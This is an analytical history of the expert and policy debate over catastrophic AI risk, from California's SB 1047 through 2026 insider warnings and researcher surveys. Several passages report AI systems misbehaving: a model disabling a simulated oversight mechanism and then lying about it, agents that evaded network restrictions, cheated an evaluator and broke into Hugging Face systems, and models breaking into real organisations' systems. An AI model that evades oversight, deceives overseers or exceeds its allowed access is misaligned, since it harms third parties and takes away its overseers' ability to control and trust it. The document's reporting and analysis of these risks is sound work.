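Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for SB 1047 in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They called the bill "the bare minimum" because companies would need no license or permission and would assess their own risks. They complained that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer rules than sandwich shops, and saw a real possibility that some of these risks would emerge within years. They argued that companies that considered the risks science fiction should not mind being accountable for them. But a company has to pay for tests and auditors whether or not the danger is real.

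The four professors predicted that rejecting the bill would look like a worse mistake within a year, once more capable models came out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This supports the professors' view of the risk more than their view of the law, because the companies took these precautions without SB 1047.

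Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had led the creation of ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. In a Fortune op-ed (Li, 2024), she argued that the bill was well-intended but would harm the American AI ecosystem. She wrote that developers could not predict every use of their models and should not be liable for other people's misuse. She also feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, in which a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and modify. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off, and that universities would lose models they needed for teaching and research. She added that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

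The deep learning critic Gary Marcus answered her in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. He wrote that the bill did not require anyone to predict every use, and required only reasonable safeguards against a few very serious harms. Marcus thought far less of current AI than Hinton did, but both supported the bill. Li also misread the bill when she objected to the kill switch. Wiener had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained, so a company did not need to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

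Li's argument about open source in general was stronger. Under the bill, a developer had to consider before release whether other people could modify its model to cause a critical harm. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. A company might therefore have had to withhold the weights of a very capable model. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, accepted this consequence. He wrote that he had always supported open source but did not consider it good in all circumstances, and that society should weigh the risks and benefits democratically.

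LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the weights of its leading models and opposed SB 1047. In July 2024 he wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI", in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced. He said Meta would be fine but AI startups "will just die". He exaggerated the threat to startups, because most could only afford to train models below the bill's cost thresholds, which it didn't cover.

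Ng made a more general argument in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb, so he argued that legislators should regulate blenders and bombs rather than motors. He gave fake product reviews and nonconsensual deepfake pornography as examples of AI applications that the government was right to act against. He also pointed out that safety researchers outside the big companies need open models to study.

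The comparison works well for most uses of AI. It works less well for a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because the harm might happen before a regulator could act on that application. It doesn't work at all for harm that a model causes on its own initiative, since a motor can't act on its own initiative. Ng's view of the law depended partly on his belief that such harms were hypothetical.

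For LeCun the disagreement was also about capability. In September Hinton endorsed a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. LeCun replied that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat. He blamed their inexperience and wild overestimates of their employers' lead.

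Each side could point to the other's connections. Lovely reported that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the opposition, had invested in Li's startup. A note under Bengio's op-ed disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange it.

### The veto

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. "We won!" Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (Ng, 2024). He thanked LeCun and Li, asked for rules "based on science, not science-fiction", and quoted Newsom's complaint that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

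Newsom agreed with Ng on little else. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used its model for anything risky. The second objection resembles Ng's, but the first is a reason for a broader law. In a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Hinton asked in the same release for "legislation with real teeth".

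Newsom asked Li to help lead a group of experts who would propose something better. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Companies that train the most capable models now have to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that these incidents include loss of control. The two sides ended up closer on transparency than the earlier talk of killing an industry had suggested, but the new law does not require outside audits or forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

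### Two attempts at common ground

In May 2024, while the bill was in the legislature, 25 researchers published a plan in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which had circulated since the previous October (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The group also included Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They did not claim to know when AI would outperform people across many critical fields, but thought everyone must take seriously the possibility that it would do so within the current decade or the next. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

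Their most useful proposal was a way for people with different forecasts to agree on a law. Governments would write strict rules in advance, and each rule would take effect automatically when AI reached a certain capability. Most of the rules would stay inactive and impose little burden if LeCun was right about the pace of progress, but they would already be in place if Hinton was right. Developers would also have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system stays within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Making that case is easy for a weak system and gets harder as systems become more capable.

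The plan depends on somebody noticing when AI reaches the capability in question. Bengio and colleagues admitted that existing tests could show that a model had a dangerous ability but could not reliably show that it lacked one. That was one reason they wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. The problem has since worsened, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

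Four of the paper's authors came from Chinese universities, and some of the same people met regularly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, independently carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its developers about its ability to do any of these. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. Hinton joined them in Shanghai in July 2025, when they called for verifiable red lines.

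These statements rebut the objection that only people in California and Oxford worry about losing control of AI. They are much weaker evidence of what most Chinese researchers think, because the organizers invited people who already took the subject seriously. The signatories also had no authority to commit their governments to anything.

### How the International AI Safety Report words disagreement

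The report that Bengio had agreed to chair after the Bletchley summit was a harder task, because some of its contributors did not share his worries. Hinton and Russell advised on it, but so did Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking inflated claims about AI. Narayanan's colleague Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Thirty governments nominated experts to an advisory panel. The writers summarized evidence and recommended no policies.

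Researchers changed how they described their disagreement over loss of control as the evidence grew. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called its likelihood "highly contentious" and warned that scientists' opinions could not replace research. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025. Its 96 contributors stated that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They found broad agreement that existing AI was not capable of causing loss of control, but reported that experts differed about the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research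 agenda from that spring, repeats the passage word for word.

This wording is more informative than a joint letter, because a reader learns what people agree on and how far apart they are on the rest. But the writers didn't say how many experts were in each of the three groups, so a legislator could not tell from the passage whether one expert in twenty thought loss of control was likely or one in two.

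Bengio's own message was stronger than the one he published as chair. In February 2025, he and his co-authors described "difficult-to-dismiss scenarios" in which AGI would put humanity's future in peril, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The two texts don't conflict, since the one he published as chair gives what a large group could accept and the paper gives what he believed, but a journalist reporting Bengio's views would give a different impression depending on which text they quoted.

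In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable AI. They dropped the treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and left broader concerns to other bodies, including a new United Nations panel. Margaret Mitchell and other critics had feared that institutions would make this kind of choice. The narrower scope may have drawn attention away from the broader concerns or only divided the work, depending on how many governments read the other assessments.

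To make disagreement about the future more precise, the 2026 report also added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It broke loss of control into separate conditions. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy the system somewhere it could do damage. Researchers can study each condition, and by then they had some results. In one experiment, a model told to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about what it had done. The report still concluded, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems could not cause a loss of control. Bengio told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several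 concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

### Paris, February 2025

In a joint foreword to the January 2025 report, the French and British technology ministers promised that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety". A few weeks later, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the next in the series that began at Bletchley Park. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce large investments and promise simpler regulation.

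Vice President JD Vance told delegates at the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI three weeks earlier. About sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security.

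Researchers were at least as worried at the time of the Paris summit as they had been at Bletchley, but politicians had become more worried about losing an economic and military race and were less receptive to the same warnings from Bengio and Hinton. A U.S. Department of Commerce official sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 report, but the United States is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition.

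### A normal technology, or superintelligence by 2027

In April 2025, two very different accounts of AI's future appeared within two weeks of each other. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They saw AI as a tool that people could and should keep under control. They did not expect its effects to be small, but they thought it would change the economy over decades.

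Narayanan and Kapoor based their main argument on a distinction between three steps that people often confuse: researchers invent better methods, companies turn these into useful products, and people and organizations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. The last step, diffusion, is slow. Factory owners got little out of electricity at first because they only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. They needed almost forty years to learn to redesign the building, the production line and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and regulators demand proof that a system works. For the same reason, they doubted that anyone would give a badly misaligned AI control over something important before it had shown its faults in less important work.

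They therefore advised governments to invest in resilience, such as better defenses against cyberattacks, and not to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They argued that such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

This was a stronger alternative to the warnings than the reassurance of 2015, because it didn't depend on AI remaining limited. The evidence on how quickly AI is spreading is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that Americans have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet, but reported use ranged from 18 percent in the information sector to 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, while others found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Using a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a company, so fast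 adoption by individuals doesn't refute the essay's argument.

*AI 2027* was a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI systems take over AI research, improve themselves rapidly and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending the systems kill nearly everyone, and in the other the United States slows down in time to keep control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, wrote it with Scott Alexander and three others. They offered it as a concrete scenario that people could criticize. It reached a much larger public than most forecasts, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

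The two accounts differ most on where AI's first large effects would occur. If AI can change the world only by being adopted in places like hospitals, courts and building sites, the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe will slow it. An AI company that uses its own models to build better ones faces hardly any of these obstacles, because it needs no approval from outside customers or regulators. The obstacles would then take effect only after the company had a system far more capable than the tools on which people had learned to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that intelligence alone does not give a system power over the world, and that research has its own bottlenecks.

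The *AI 2027* team later moved its dates, first later and then earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. That November, members of both teams published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved the problem of aligning it with human intentions, and that it should not yet control critical systems. Both teams wanted more transparency from AI companies. They also agreed that AI able to do essentially everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed, mainly about whether it would arrive soon.

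### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a new statement. Its signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to remain in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao signed, along with Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 800 people had signed at first, and more than 100,000 had by the end of the year. Hinton's public position on policy had changed considerably since 2023, when he did not sign the request for a six-month pause. He was now asking for a ban with no end date, though it was narrower than the pause because companies could keep building any AI that fell short of superintelligence.

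The first condition made expert agreement part of the proposed law, but the signatories did not say who would measure that agreement or how much of it would count as broad. Judging by the three opinions in the International AI Safety Report, the condition was far from being met. On the second condition, the institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent of whom thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

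Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, did not sign this time. Their companies were working toward the kind of system the signatories wanted banned. LeCun didn't sign either, which was consistent with his view that nobody yet had a design to regulate. Dean Ball, who had recently advised the White House on AI, gave the most substantial public reason for refusing. He thought the statement was too vague to turn into policy, and he asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe if nobody was allowed to build it. He also feared that permission to do the research would go to a government-backed monopoly, which he considered more dangerous than competition.

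Ball's objection is serious because the signatories proposed no institution to do this work, but less so if researchers can learn enough from weaker systems, which the statement would not have banned. Russell replied to such critics that the proposal was hardly a ban in the usual sense, since it only required adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers said might cause human extinction.

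## 2026: warnings from staff inside the AI companies

Dario Amodei and more than a thousand other people who worked for AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026. It made a milder request than the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, published nine months earlier, which Amodei did not sign. The *Pacing the Frontier* website lists 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the day after publication.

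### The request of July 2026

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. This would start what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, a process I. J. Good described in 1965. They thought it was hard to predict how much progress would speed up, but saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development.

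The signatories wanted only the option of slowing AI later. They proposed no pause, date or limit on what companies may build, made no promises on their employers' behalf, and did not mention extinction. Somebody who thought slowing AI in 2026 would be a mistake could still have signed, which helps explain why they were joined by people who had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. These included Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who led safety work at Google. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, also signed, and commented that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Yann LeCun, long Meta's most prominent scientist, had spent a decade telling the public nearly the opposite.

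Some signatories wanted much more than the joint text requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Because all the signatories worked in the industry, the list is better evidence of insiders' views than the 2023 letter, which anyone could sign. But these companies employ far more people than signed, so the list doesn't show what share of insiders agreed.

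The request came after a security failure at OpenAI, which was training and testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Between May and July, the agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems.

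### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and private companies should not make such a decision alone.

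Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who led Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI, as replying that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This is direct testimony about private beliefs, which public statements can't provide. But many people join Anthropic because they already care about safety, so the two men's impressions can't be extended to the rest of the field.

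The reply that drew the most attention came from Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behavior match what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he considered the risk from the models in use at the time to be low.

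Paul Christiano added his support a day after Coxon resigned. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and others in 2016. He was joining the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He expected that if people built a superintelligence without more robust alignment, they would permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die.

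Later that month Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". He spoke in one of a series of videos in which current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind explained their concerns. The nonprofit Palisade Research collected the videos, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

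### Why a familiar number shocked people

Similar figures had been public for years. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had given some, and Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". But Amodei and Hubinger were describing different events. Things could go really badly without anyone dying, while Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years.

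Few members of the public would have noticed that difference, so it can't explain much of the reaction. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days.

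Lichtenberg's main explanation is that people had turned against the industry for other reasons. A majority came to oppose new data centers in February and March 2026, and in a recent survey 77 percent of respondents worried that electricity would cost more. A frightening message about AI companies therefore reached many people who already disliked them. That doesn't fully explain why Coxon's post did so much better than Sharma's, which appeared just as opinion was turning. It probably also mattered that that summer's break-ins happened between the two posts, and that a senior colleague who still worked at Anthropic confirmed what Coxon said.

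Publicity also helped the post spread. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert doubts that anyone involved expected the post to spread so far. It may have kept spreading partly because people tend to find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, a process economists call an availability cascade. As Lichtenberg points out, a true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims. The attention also affected politicians. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to restrict development.

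People outside the laboratories also understood the number differently. A researcher who says 10 percent is stating a degree of belief, since there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. The researcher would be about as surprised by extinction as by drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Christiano said that his figures conveyed how big he thought the problem was, and he did not claim that they came from a model that gave precise or stable answers. Inside a laboratory such a figure "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

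Most people encounter probabilities of disaster for aircraft and medicines, where the figures are based on counts of flights or patients. Axios compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. Some people took Hubinger's statement as a threat, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, who titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

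Gold (2026), an engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a researcher who gives a percentage for this risk implies an expertise that nobody has. Journalists and other nontechnical people take the number as an expert's estimate, but no field has a track record of predicting such an event. Gold is right that the number isn't a measurement, and researchers who quote one to the public should say so. But that doesn't mean the public overreacted. Passengers would be right to get off an aircraft if the engineers who knew it best could not calculate its risk and guessed a one in ten chance of a crash.

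### Amodei and Altman call for slower progress

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

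He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

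Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once. Sam Altman replied in a post the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (reproduced in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk also agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work.

OpenAI had been moving this way for some time. In July Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI paused some work on models because one of them posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. On 7 September Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the stakes, though he also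 thought people would need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic changed its message more abruptly. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

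The two men had promised less than the headlines suggested. Evaluators can report whether a company keeps its word, but having them there does not slow development, and the steps that would slow it depended on rivals and governments. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast". Both companies released new models that month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot". He thought they exaggerated how much they needed one another's agreement, and that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Anthropic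 was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He wrote that it "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research but a poor answer to the rest of the 2023 letter, whose signatories also wanted time to write shared safety rules and set up regulators. Work on both could have begun before any model was dangerous, and in 2026 Amodei was urgently asking for both.

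### Researchers who still rejected the warning

LeCun, who had left Meta and was running a company called AMI Labs, told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and that Amodei was "deluded". Forlini (2026) published the interview on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed that summer's incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their models. This fits his view since 2019 that engineers will fix AI's faults as they appear. A leak explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked other companies' computers or why, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report, they built a new message board within days of OpenAI wiping the old one.

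Other critics accepted much more. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter on language models, considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. But he thought people should debate the chances of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or biological attacks, and that dismissing these because they had not happened yet was harmful. He believed Coxon was sincere, and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, held similar views. He also thought many of them were out of touch because they lived among people who talked about AI with "a religious energy".

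Lambert's technical objection was to runaway self-improvement. He expected "lossy self-improvement" instead, in which AI would help researchers a great deal but people would still have to decide how to build models and where to spend computing power, which would slow progress. He wrote that models were already superhuman at some mathematics and software engineering but still weak in intuition and creativity, and that progress in one skill need not carry over to others. He acknowledged that the researchers who disagreed with him had been right about AI "again and again", but that did not guarantee that their next forecast would be right. His argument resembles François Chollet's of 2017 and has the same limit, since bottlenecks can delay a danger without preventing it.

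Gary Marcus had signed the 2023 pause letter and supported California's safety bill, but he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and argued that Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought, but that some of what Coxon said about the future was speculation outside his expertise.

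Security specialists interviewed by Scientific American took a similar middle position. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that they thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. In 2015, researchers who reassured the public had relied heavily on the argument that dangerous AI was far away. Lambert, Marcus and these specialists already saw something to guard against, and the main claim they rejected was that AI might soon kill everyone.

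### November and December: a delayed training run

The companies then had to decide what pacing meant in practice. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in October Altman went over three proposals with OpenAI's staff, all of which the industry had discussed. It predicted that the company would soon find it hard to agree on one.

Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. He also proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable,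 because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits were great, and he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, but complained that Amodei asserted without argument that careful companies could make the risks very small. The delay at least required a real sacrifice from Anthropic, which the promise to admit evaluators hardly had. But it was less than a quarter as long as the pause researchers had requested in 2023, it applied to only one company, and smaller-scale research continued during it.

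## What researchers said in anonymous surveys

Jacob Coxon said that senior people at AI companies were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. Anonymous surveys are the best available check on whether this was also true of researchers in general. The surveys began before the public message changed, and they suggest that researchers changed their minds about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but hardly at all about how dangerous it would be.

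### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups about future AI: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They wrote to about 550 people, and 170 answered. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median highly cited author gave the same odds for 2050.

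Respondents put the chance that the machine's long-run effect would be extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe, at 18 percent on average. The average among the 29 highly cited authors who answered was 8 percent. People who travel to a conference about AGI probably already think AGI is possible and important, so the lower figure is a better guide to the field. Even that figure is inconsistent with the 2015 comparison of AI danger to overpopulation on Mars, and most respondents expected the machine much sooner than Andrew Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years."

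### The survey that AI Impacts repeated

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at certain leading venues, whatever they thought about AGI. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2023 the group added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. It offered them $50 each and sent many reminders, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016.

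Grace and her colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's definition, so the dates from the two surveys are not directly comparable. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, "think feasibility, not adoption", and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year when the averaged curve reaches 50 percent.

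For the question about danger, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Share of those invited | 21% | 17% | 15% |
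| Even odds of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can do every occupation by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two open letters of 2023 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also covered more venues, but that doesn't seem to explain the change, because the 58 percent of respondents who had published at the two original conferences answered much as everyone else did.

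The well-known researchers who changed their views moved their capability forecasts in the same direction as their field. Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 forecast for human-level AI was a little later than the survey's first estimate. In 2023, he and Yoshua Bengio expected it a little sooner than the survey's respondents did.

Researchers' median estimate of the danger, by contrast, was the same in 2023 as in 2016. Oren Etzioni announced in 2016 that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, but that year the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 5 percent chance to outcomes such as human extinction. The median was 5 percent again in 2023, a few months after hundreds of researchers had signed a one-sentence public statement about extinction. Other measures of worry fell between 2022 and 2023. The mean chance given to an extremely bad outcome went from 14 to 9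 percent, and the share of respondents who put it at 10 percent or more went from 48 to 38 percent. Part of that fall may be an artifact, because only 73 percent of respondents finished the 2022 survey, against 95 percent in 2023, and those who gave up in 2022 may have been less worried. Even so, the answers show no sign of the growing fear that a newspaper reader would have noticed in 2023.

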